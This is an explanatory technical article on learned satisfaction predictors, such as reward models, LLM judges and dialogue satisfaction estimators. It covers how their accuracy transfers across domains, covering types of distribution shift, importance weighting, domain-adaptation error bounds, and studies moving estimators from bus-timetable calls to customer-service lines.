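# Transfer of learned satisfaction predictors across domains and deployment contexts

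## Satisfaction predictors and what it means for one to transfer

A satisfaction predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates how satisfied people are, or would be, with what an AI system says or does. Companies want these estimates because most users never report whether they are satisfied. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) asked users of the coding agent OpenHands to rate its work out of five stars, but users rated only about 5% of sessions (*How can we assess human-agent interactions?*). A predictor can estimate the missing ratings. Developers use its estimates to monitor a product, choose between two versions of a system, pick the best of several candidate responses, or train the system itself.

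Satisfaction predictors include several kinds of model. Satisfaction estimators for dialogue read a conversation and output a rating. Reward models score a response to a prompt, usually after training on people's choices between two responses. Other models predict some behaviour that suggests satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up. A general-purpose large language model (LLM) can also serve as a predictor when instructed to grade responses, and is then called an LLM judge.

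Suppose a company trains a predictor on English customer-service chats. Some customers rate their chats from 1 to 5, and the predictor learns to predict those ratings from the text. Later the company launches a coding assistant for developers who write in Hindi. The company has almost no ratings for the new product, so it runs the old predictor on the new sessions and gets an average predicted rating of 4.1. The customer-service chats, with their language, users and system, are the predictor's source context, and the Hindi coding sessions are its target context. The predictor transfers to the extent that it stays accurate in the target context. The 4.1 average on its own is not evidence of transfer, because the predictor outputs a number for any text.

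Chen and colleagues have evidence on one part of this jump, the move from conversation to coding agents. LLM-based methods estimate satisfaction with ordinary dialogue well, but when three LLM judges read full OpenHands sessions, their scores correlated only 0.14 to 0.23 with the users' own ratings. The best model the researchers trained on OpenHands ratings reached 0.29, which is still weak. The judges were also too harsh, and their scores were off by 1.7 to 2.05 stars on average, compared with about one star for the trained models.

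### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest predictors take a prompt and a response, but many take more of the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor Meta built that reads up to ten turns of history along with the latest prompt and response. It predicts "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Agent sessions are too long for this to work well with few labels, so Chen and colleagues first reduced each session to 15 features. These include the tone of the user's messages, signs that the agent ignored an instruction, and whether it pushed code to a repository. Predictors can also use facts about the user. The one in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes a user profile and a summary of how the same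 user rated earlier conversations.

A satisfaction predictor's output may be a score, a class or a probability. The evaluator that Wang and colleagues built gives a score from 1 to 5 and a class, with 4 and 5 counting as satisfied. Meta's model gives the probability that a message will receive a heart. A reward model gives a number with no unit, which becomes a probability only when compared with the number for another response.

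A predictor's inputs limit the settings it can transfer to. In the OpenHands data, the two most useful features were code pushes and the sentiment of the user's messages, but a chat about a refund contains no code pushes.

### Four kinds of training label

Satisfaction is a state of the user that depends on whether the system met their needs, goals or preferences. Nobody can record it directly, so every predictor learns from a proxy.

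The closest stand-in for satisfaction is a first-person rating, a score from the person who used the system. These ratings leave out everyone who declines to answer. OpenHands users who gave ratings had sent more messages than those who did not, though their sessions were much alike on the other features. People also use the scale differently, so one user's 3 may be another's 4. Wang and colleagues adjust for this by mapping the predictor's raw scores onto the distribution of each user's past ratings.

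Because such ratings are scarce, many datasets rely on annotators, who read someone else's conversation and judge how satisfied the user was. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hired 40 annotators to label 6,800 dialogues for the USS dataset, described in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*. The scale ran from 1, where the system fails to understand and fulfil the request, to 5, where it does both completely and efficiently. The annotators agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.574, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

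Annotators who agree with each other can still disagree with the user. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected ratings of the same Chinese search conversations from the users and from outsiders, and found considerable differences alongside some consistency. How closely annotators match users depends heavily on the instructions they are given. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.76 with users' own ratings under one annotation scheme and 0.32 under another.

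Some of this gap may be impossible to close, since users often do not write down what they feel. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction that ChatGPT users had reported themselves, mainly from each user's next message. Their best model achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of about 33%, compared with 17.8% for guessing. The dataset had only 824 user messages, so more data might raise that score.

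Reward models mostly learn from people choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. Choosing spares people from deciding what a rating of 4 means, but it doesn't record how satisfied they were with either response. A developer who picks the less broken of two broken scripts produces the same label as one who picks between two scripts that work. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous systems, lets them answer "both bad". Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, dropped those votes from their sample, along with ties. That is reasonable when the goal is to rank systems, but it discards the clearest reports of dissatisfaction.

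User signals are behaviours that a product records, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a decision to keep chatting. They are free to collect but leave out the reason for the behaviour. At Meta, only about 0.1% of messages get a Love reaction. These reactions cluster in emotional conversation, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one to say goodbye. A message that contains "bye" is twice as likely as average to get one. Every message without a Love reaction is also treated as a negative in the training data, although plenty of satisfied users presumably never leave one. Han and colleagues state that the reaction is a practical proxy and that they do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

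A predictor could therefore reproduce its labels perfectly and still be wrong about satisfaction.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score that a reward model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The model assumes that the probability of a person preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

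$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores so as to reduce the average of $-\log P$ over the choices that people actually made. Here that loss is about 0.31 if the person chose $y_1$ and 1.31 if the person chose $y_2$, so a surprising choice moves the scores more.

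The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. A single score therefore cannot be read as a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises anyone who needs a probability to add a separate calibration step.

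The same algebra allows a different constant for each prompt, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. A 2.0 on a refund question therefore need not mean the same as a 2.0 on a Hindi debugging question. These constants cancel when two systems answer an identical set of prompts, so their average scores are comparable. When two products receive different prompts, a higher average for one may not be evidence that its users are happier.

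### Measures of accuracy

Six measures recur in research on transfer. The last column gives the result of pure guessing.

| Measure | What it computes | Guessing gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of response pairs in which the predictor gives the higher score to the response people preferred | 50% |
| Correlation | How closely predictions and labels rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | 0 |
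| Unweighted average recall (UAR) | Share of each class's true members that the predictor finds, averaged with equal weight per class | 50% for two classes, 20% for five |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy; lower is better | No fixed value |
| AUROC | Probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | 0.5 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection | Share of negative cases that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of positive cases; lower is better | 95% |

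UAR exists because satisfaction labels are lopsided. In the Chinese e-commerce part of the USS dataset, annotators rated 45,005 of 54,517 user turns a 3. A predictor that always answers 3 would be right on 83% of these turns, but its UAR would be 20%, no better than guessing.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) compute a reward model's ECE by taking the Bradley–Terry probability of the higher-scoring response as the model's confidence. They sort predictions into ten equal-width confidence bins, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If the model's average confidence in a bin is 80% and it is right 65% of the time, the gap for that bin is 15 points. A low ECE does not imply a useful predictor, since one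 that flips a coin on every pair and states 50% confidence has an ECE of about zero.

Pearson correlation compares values, while Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau compare only order. None of these measures changes if every prediction is one star too high, and neither does AUROC. LeVine and colleagues use AUROC, together with the false positive rate at 95% detection, to test whether a detector can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

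### Three grades of transfer

The easiest task for a predictor in a new context is to rank whole systems correctly. It scores many responses from each system, and the average scores should rank the systems as users would. Errors on individual responses matter little if they affect all systems about equally. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average predictions correlated 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta then measured with live users.

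Han and Kim tested five LLM judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. All five had low agreement with individual human votes (median kappa 0.22), partly because a single user's vote is a noisy standard. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a kappa of 0.27, ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (2 of the 36 system pairs in the wrong order). GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, reached a tau of only 0.17 (15 pairs in the wrong order). Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems relative to the voters, and averaging over more responses does not remove that kind of bias. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) compared 48 judges, including reward models, and found that the better judges of single responses were not always the better rankers of systems. A judge can make few mistakes overall and still misplace one system if most of its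 mistakes favour that system.

Ranking responses to the same prompt is usually harder, and a product must do it when it generates several candidates and shows the user one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores overall, which many teams would accept. Within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the top-scoring response captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection offers over random choice. The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation, 81% in the reference scores, was between prompts. Some prompts draw weak answers from every system, and a judge can detect this even if it can't tell the answers apart. The scoring format also hurt selection, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores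 and two thirds of pairs tied. When Landesberg showed it two responses side by side, on a separate set of matched pairs, the captured gain rose from 21% to 61%.

The most demanding grade is the right absolute level, where a predicted 4.1 means that users would give 4.1. Meta's predictor ordered chatbot versions well but did not meet this standard. Its average prediction for the baseline version was 0.022, while the live rate of Love reactions was about 0.001. The predictions were probably about twenty times too high because Meta enriched the training data until one example in ten had a Love reaction. A predictor can also get the order right but exaggerate the gaps. Gera and colleagues found that where people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, the figure from Llama 3.1 405B's judgments tended to be above 90%. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 LLM judges correlated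 at 0.80 or better with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test of whether they gave the same scores as people.

A predictor can meet a higher one of these grades without meeting the lower ones. For example, a predictor that output the average user rating, 4.07, for every OpenHands session would get the overall level exactly right but could not rank the sessions. An accurate level is of little use unless it also holds for particular groups of sessions.

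### The valid range

A predictor's valid range is the set of inputs, users and systems for which its measured error stays within a stated tolerance. The right error measure and tolerance depend on the decision at hand. Meta's evidence indicates that its predictor is valid for ranking new versions of the same chatbot by how many hearts they will attract, but not for forecasting the number of hearts. Han and colleagues also found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

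The error also has to be measured. The customer-service company might be able to say that its predictor's weekly averages fall within 0.3 stars of real ratings for English chats about orders and refunds with the current service bot. Hindi coding sessions stay outside the valid range until someone collects ratings from those developers and compares them with the predictions, even if the predictor happens to work there. If the company only wants to know which of two versions of the coding assistant is better, the comparison has to show that the predictor ranks versions correctly. To report the 4.1 as a satisfaction score, the company would also have to show that the predicted scores are close to the real ratings.

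## Why a predictor fails outside the data it was fitted on

A satisfaction predictor can lose accuracy in a new product because people there have different conversations, or because they rate similar conversations differently. More ratings from the old product may help with different conversations, but they can't reveal that people's standards differ. To separate these causes, let $x$ be everything the predictor receives about a conversation and let $s$ be the satisfaction label. The probability of a conversation and label occurring together splits into two parts:

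$$P(x, s) = P(x)\,P(s \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ describes which conversations happen, and $P(s \mid x)$ describes how people rate a given conversation. The subscripts $S$ and $T$ denote the source and target contexts.

### Four kinds of shift

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(s \mid x)$ | After a storm, a shop's customers ask about late parcels more than refunds, but any given chat would still get the same rating |
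| Concept shift | $P(s \mid x)$ | In the pure case, $P(x)$ | Customers get used to faster bots and give a 3 to chats that they would once have given a 5 |
| Change in the base rate, or label shift | $P(s)$ | $P(x \mid s)$ | A warehouse failure leaves fewer customers satisfied, but satisfied and dissatisfied customers each write as they did before |
| Change in use of the rating scale | The rating people give for the same level of satisfaction | How satisfied a given conversation leaves them | Users in a new market keep the 5 for exceptional service |

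A change in the base rate also changes $P(s \mid x)$. Suppose 80% of the shop's customers are satisfied, and that 10% of satisfied customers and 20% of dissatisfied ones end the chat with a bare "ok". Of every 100 chats, 12 then end in "ok", and 8 of those 12 customers are satisfied. If a warehouse failure cuts satisfaction to 50%, 15 chats in 100 end in "ok", and only 5 of those 15 customers are satisfied. A predictor fitted before the failure still gives these chats a two-thirds chance of satisfaction, although the correct figure is now one third. Its AUROC does not change, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank satisfied customers above dissatisfied ones, and neither group writes differently after the failure.

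Changes in how people use the rating scale are also concept shift if $s$ is the reported rating. They can reverse a comparison of averages even when everyone's ratings move in the same direction. Suppose system A always gets a 4, while system B gets a 5 half the time and a 2 the other half. A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.5. If users in a new market give a 3 wherever the old users gave a 4, and otherwise rate as before, B has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.0.

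The kind of shift depends partly on what $x$ contains. A long explanation might earn a 5 from a beginner and a 2 from a professional. Moving from beginners to professionals is a concept shift if the predictor receives only the text, but a covariate shift if it also receives the user's level of experience. Similarly, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, model outcomes in social science experiments as depending on observed and unobserved characteristics of the participants, so a change in the unobserved ones appears as a change in how outcomes depend on the observed ones. The Hindi coding assistant from the previous section probably involves all four shifts at once.

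### Importance weighting

Covariate shift would not harm a predictor that had learned $P(s \mid x)$ exactly. Real predictors only approximate it, and training makes the approximation best where source conversations are common. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that unlimited data does not necessarily fix this. A reward model fitted to one AI model's responses converges on the best approximation for those responses, which is generally not the best one for a different model's responses.

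The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts each source example in proportion to how much more common it is in the target context. If $\ell(x, s)$ is the predictor's loss on one example, then under covariate shift

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(x,s)] = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell(x,s)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The term $P(s \mid x)$ cancels from the weight because it is the same in both contexts. Suppose 80% of source chats concern refunds and 20% concern late parcels, and the predictor is wrong on 10% of the refund chats and 30% of the parcel chats. Its source error is 14%. If the target has equal numbers of each, refund chats get a weight of 0.625 and parcel chats a weight of 2.5. The weighted error is 20%, which equals the target error. A developer can also use these weights during training to fit the predictor to the target mix.

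The method fails where source data are absent, and it is nearly as unreliable where they are very sparse. If Hindi coding sessions make up half of the target and none of the source, their weight is one half divided by zero, and there are no ratings to weight. If they make up 0.1% of the source, each gets a weight of 500. In a sample of 5,000 rated chats, about five would then carry half of the total weight, so a few unusual ratings could shift the estimate substantially.

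Ackermann and colleagues encountered this variance when they applied importance weighting to reward models. Their source data are responses from an original language model, and the target is the same model after further training, so the weight is the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions give to a pair of responses. A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so the weights are always defined, but they can be very large. The researchers reduced the variation by raising the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. On a summarisation task, the corrected method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as measured by a separate reward model rather than human judges.

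Most of that gain may have come from a change to the penalty rather than from the weights. The penalty keeps the new model close to an earlier version, and the method also changes which earlier version is used. In a single-run comparison, the full method gained about 12 points, and changing the penalty alone gained about 8.

Weighting can also do damage if $P(s \mid x)$ changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs an abstract pair of cases, restated here in terms of chat length. Source users are satisfied with most chats, dissatisfied with fairly long ones, and satisfied with the very longest. The predictor can only learn one cut-off, predicting satisfaction below it and dissatisfaction above. Fitted to the source chats without weighting, it puts the cut-off where the fairly long chats begin and predicts dissatisfaction with everything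 longer. The target contains only the very longest chats, so weighting moves the cut-off above them and the predictor calls them all satisfying. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if target users agree with source users about these chats, but raises it from zero to 100% if they dislike them. The source ratings and unrated target chats are identical in the two cases.

The covariate shift assumption rules out the bad case here, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that it gives little protection in general. It requires only that a conversation occurring in both the source and target contexts would get the same rating in each. Long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so a target context can satisfy the assumption however its users rate their conversations. They construct two target contexts that no method can tell apart without target labels, where any predictor with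 low error on one has high error on the other. Real products are unlikely to be this extreme, but such cases still have to be ruled out. They are ruled out if the source and target inputs are similar and some single predictor works well in both contexts.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, combine those two conditions in one inequality. It covers predictors that choose between two classes, such as satisfied and dissatisfied. Let $H$ be the set of predictors that the training method can produce, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of predictor $h$ in the source and target contexts. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

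$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(P_S, P_T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what a developer measures on held-out source ratings.

The distance $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two predictors in $H$ can differ between source and target inputs. If two predictors disagree on 10% of source chats and 40% of target chats, the gap is 30 points. The distance is twice the largest such gap over all pairs. Measuring it requires no ratings, but finding the largest gap exactly is usually infeasible. A common approximation is to train a classifier to tell source chats from target chats. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the estimated distance is zero.

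The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single predictor for both contexts. It is large when no predictor in $H$ is accurate for both sets of users.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint predictor, $h^*$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on target chats. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source chats by at most half the distance. Their disagreement rate on source chats is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

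Computing $\lambda$ requires the error of $h^*$ on target chats, which cannot be measured without target ratings. Ben-David and colleagues also note that someone with enough target ratings to measure $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source predictor. They assumed $\lambda$ was negligible in their own experiments, where the task was to tell Amazon reviews of one or two stars from those of four or five, with clothing as the target category. More distant source categories led to higher target error, as the theory implies, but for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, too large for the bound to be useful as a number. A small $\lambda$ is plausible for reviews, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for a book and a kitchen appliance. It is a riskier assumption for chatbot conversations, in which users often do not say how they feel.

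Some later bounds leave out the third term. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, prove that a reward model's target error is at most its source error plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets of inputs. The bound has no third term because the proof assumes one true reward function for both contexts, which excludes concept shift by definition. Their method trains a reward model so that source and target texts have similar internal representations.

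The results vary with how plausible that assumption is. In one test, the source was a tidied-up rewrite of Reddit answers and the target was Reddit answers in their original form, so the standard of judgement stayed the same. Matching the inputs raised average accuracy from 0.67 to 0.70, compared with about 0.73 for a model trained on target preferences. In another test, the source was scores for short fragments of argument and the target was scores for whole student essays. Matching the inputs raised the correlation with the real scores from 0.52 to 0.58, but training on target scores gave 0.86. Matching therefore closed more than half of the gap in the Reddit test and less than a fifth in the essay test. Graders may well look for different things in an essay than in a fragment, though the difference in length could also be part of the reason.

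### A shortcut worked through

In a hypothetical product, half of the rated chats are role-play and half are image requests. Users rate 80% of the role-play chats and 30% of the image requests positively.

| Per 100 rated chats | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 | 10 |
| Image requests | 15 | 35 |

Suppose a predictor has learned only to recognise the activity, and gives every role-play chat a score of 0.8 and every image request a score of 0.3. Its AUROC is the probability that a random positive chat scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Role-play accounts for 40 of the 55 positive chats, and image requests account for 35 of the 45 negative ones, so the predictor ranks 57% of pairs correctly ($0.73 \times 0.78$). In another 37% of pairs, both chats involve the same activity and their scores tie. The AUROC is therefore $0.57 + 0.37/2$, or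 about 0.75. Within either activity every pair is a tie, so the AUROC there is 0.50.

A developer who checked only the overall figure would conclude that the predictor had learned something about satisfaction. In a second product with the two rates swapped, to 80% positive ratings for image requests and 30% for role-play, the AUROC falls to about 0.25. The average prediction still matches the true share of positive ratings, at 55%, so a dashboard of weekly averages would show no problem even though the ranking was reversed.

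The swap can happen even if what people want stays the same. Suppose that users of both products are satisfied exactly when the system does what they asked, and the second product simply has a better image generator and a worse role-play model. The same conversation would then get the same rating in both products, which makes this a covariate shift. However, the predictor uses only the activity, and the share of satisfied users within each activity has changed. A predictor that relies on a shortcut can therefore fail under covariate shift just as it would under concept shift.

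The bound shows that detecting this failure requires target labels. If we treat the predictor as calling all role-play chats satisfying and all image requests unsatisfying, its error is 25% in the first product and 75% in the second. If every predictor in $H$ uses only the activity, the distance is zero, because both products have an even mix of activities. The best joint predictor calls everything satisfying and is wrong 45% of the time in each product, so $\lambda$ is 0.90. The rise in error is therefore reflected only in $\lambda$, which nobody can measure without target labels.

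If $H$ also contains a predictor that checks whether the system did what the user asked, $\lambda$ drops to zero. This predictor and the activity predictor disagree on 25% of chats in the first product and 75% in the second, so half the distance is 0.50. The bound is then $0.25 + 0.50 + 0 = 0.75$, which equals the true error of 75%. Unrated chats are then enough to detect the danger, provided that someone measures both whether requests were fulfilled and which activity they belonged to.

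Source ratings may not determine which of several rules a predictor learns. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Some of these disagreements were probably between responses of similar quality. More worryingly, a model's top picks got clearly lower scores from models with other pretraining seeds. The familiar data had not determined how the models would score the unusual responses that selection tends to find.

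### Reward scores have no common zero

Reward models trained on choices have a further problem when moved to new prompts: their scores may include a different constant for each prompt, as mentioned earlier. To prove this, take any reward model $r(x, y)$ and add an arbitrary function $c(x)$ of the prompt, so that $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) + c(x) - r(x, y_2) - c(x) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

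The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ assign every choice the same probability and have the same training loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used way to train language models on preferences, states this as a lemma and calls it a well-known under-specification of such models.

Adding 5 to every refund score could therefore lift all the refund answers above all the coding answers without changing the loss. A trained network still settles on some offset for each prompt, and these offsets may carry useful information because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts. But the choices did not determine the offsets, and more choices of the same kind would not help. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, notes that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code,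 the data give no basis for comparing poem scores with code scores.

Pairwise accuracy can't reveal the problem, because it too compares only responses to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark in both the source and target contexts even if its average scores in the two aren't comparable.

Two known fixes remove the ambiguity, but neither gives an absolute level of satisfaction. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. This sets the offset by convention, so a pair of useless answers and a pair of excellent ones both end up centred near zero. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces a response's score with the share of reference responses to the same prompt that it outscores. Any offset cancels because it shifts all scores for that prompt equally. With 100 reference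 responses, this share is within about 0.14 of its true value at least 95% of the time. The share is still relative, so a response that beats 90% of the alternatives may be poor if the alternatives are worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that predictors trained on ratings of single responses do not have this ambiguity, because each label fixes a level. That level can still be wrong in a new context if users there rate differently.

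### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift

A company with no target ratings might want an automatic test that detects when the predictor stops working. The test may use any number of target conversations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the predictor's outputs $r(x_1), \dots, r(x_n)$ and all of the source data. Two possible worlds could have the same $P_T(x)$. In world A, target users rate conversations as source users did. In world B, they rate them differently, and the predictor is badly wrong.

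1. The conversations have the same distribution in both worlds, by assumption.
2. The predictor's outputs depend only on the conversations, so they also have the same distribution in both worlds.
3. The source data are the same in both worlds.
4. Everything the test uses therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does its result.

If the test raises a false alarm in 5% of the weeks when the predictor works, it also raises an alarm in 5% of the weeks when the predictor fails. More sophisticated tests have the same limit, because confidence scores, internal activations and disagreement among several predictors also depend only on the conversations. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this in two domains of automated risk decisions. Pure concept shift produced exactly zero change in every monitoring measure, in every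 time window.

The same visible change in the inputs can have several explanations, so seeing the change does not solve the problem on its own. In the warehouse example, the share of chats ending in "ok" rose from 12% to 15%. If this is covariate shift, customers who write "ok" are as likely to be satisfied as before, and overall satisfaction is still about 80%. If it is a change in the base rate, satisfaction has fallen to 50%. A company that sees only the chats cannot tell which figure is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, target accuracy can be worked out from source data and target inputs only if they uniquely determine $P_T(s \mid x)$, and no single estimation method works for every kind of shift.

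Further assumptions can make an estimate possible. For example, *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the labels and a few features shift, and proves that target performance can then be identified without target labels. The estimate is only as trustworthy as this assumption, which unrated chats may not be enough to check.

Pure concept shift is probably rare. When users start to want something different, they usually also ask for different things, rephrase more requests or complain more, and these changes show up in the conversations. Jin and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for such a link, although it comes from psychology experiments. They analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, in which different laboratories had repeated the same experiments, and tested how well a result from one site predicted the result at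 another. Adjusting for differences in participants' age, gender, education, income and politics was not enough, so something like concept shift was present. But on a standardised scale, the shift that remained after adjustment was usually no larger than the shift in those measured characteristics. Prediction intervals that assumed this limit were reliable and much narrower than worst-case intervals.

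If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a small change in the conversations would suggest a small change in how people rate them, so monitoring inputs would be reasonable in an established product with a stable audience. The pattern depends on many small, accidental differences between sites, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may not hold when recruitment changes, as when one study uses students and the next uses only middle-aged participants. Replacing English-speaking shoppers with Hindi-speaking developers is a change of this kind. Training an AI model to raise the predictor's score also breaks the pattern, because training favors responses the predictor overrates and the resulting differences are not accidental. Even in a stable product, users whose expectations have risen may keep typing the same requests for a while, so unchanged inputs are weaker evidence that ratings have stayed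 the same than changed inputs are that ratings have shifted.

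## Moving a dialogue satisfaction estimator to a new domain

The earliest sustained work on moving a satisfaction predictor to a new setting comes from spoken dialogue systems, the phone lines and voice assistants that look up bus times or book restaurants. It runs from 1997 to about 2021. Here, a domain is the subject a system deals with. Most of the tests change the subject but keep a similar kind of conversation, in which the user has a definite goal and the system asks for the details it needs. Most of the estimators still lost accuracy, although this is a much smaller change than moving from English customer service to Hindi coding sessions.

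### From PARADISE to Interaction Quality

PARADISE, a method that Marilyn Walker and colleagues introduced in 1997 and developed further in 2000, uses linear regression to estimate user satisfaction. Users fill in a questionnaire after each conversation, and the regression is fitted to predict their ratings from task success and from burdens such as time, turns and misheard answers. Developers can then apply the fitted weights to conversations that have no questionnaire.

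Later researchers criticised several parts of PARADISE. Measuring task success requires knowing what the user wanted, and developers usually know that only in experiments where they set the task. *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) adds that satisfaction may not depend linearly on the measurements. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* cites a 2019 survey's criticism that PARADISE generalises poorly across populations that mix novices with experienced users.

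Alexander Schmitt and colleagues developed an alternative called Interaction Quality (IQ) in the early 2010s. At every turn of a recorded call, experts rate how well the call has gone so far from 1 to 5. Schmitt and colleagues used experts because users' own ratings vary a great deal. The standard dataset, LEGO, contains calls to Let's Go, a phone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. Ultes and colleagues trained their estimator on 200 of these calls (4,885 turns) and used the median of three experts' ratings as the label for each turn.

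Their estimator has 16 inputs, none of them specific to buses. They include whether the speech recogniser understood the caller, how confident it was, and whether the system repeated its question, along with counts over the last three exchanges and the whole call. A system that asks the same question three times annoys callers whether they are asking about buses or hotels, so there is good reason to expect such an estimator to transfer.

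These inputs still depend on the system that produces them. Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore (2017), in *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, trained and tested estimators on bus calls with and without the inputs specific to the bus line. On an early set of calls, leaving out the bus-specific inputs lowered the rank correlation only from 0.78 to 0.77. On a larger set that also included later calls, it fell from 0.70 to 0.61. The researchers suspect that parts of the phone system had changed between the earlier and later calls, so that, for example, a recogniser's confidence score no longer meant the same thing.

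### From bus calls to customer service

Stoyanchev and colleagues then tried the bus estimator on two commercial phone services, one for device support and one for hospitality. They took 60 calls from each, with about 400 turns per service, and had two annotators rate them for IQ. The table compares estimators trained on calls from the service itself, on bus calls alone, and on bus calls plus a few from the service.

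| Service | Training data | Rank correlation | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device support | 54 calls from the service | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Device support | Bus calls only | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Device support | Bus calls and 12 from the service | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Device support | Bus calls and 30 from the service | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Hospitality | 54 calls from the service | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Hospitality | Bus calls only | 0.37 | 0.40 |
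| Hospitality | Bus calls and 12 from the service | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Hospitality | Bus calls and 30 from the service | 0.46 | 0.41 |

On device support, the bus estimator reached 94% of the rank correlation of the estimator trained in that domain. On hospitality it reached only 65%, and the study does not explain the difference. The two services have equally short calls and almost the same average ratings, and they share seven of the ten most influential inputs in a regression.

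The 94% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline estimator was trained on only 54 short calls. The bus data had about 6,300 turns, while each service's own training set had fewer than 400. The two annotators' ratings of the same device-support calls correlated at 0.72, so a better estimator than either of these was probably possible.

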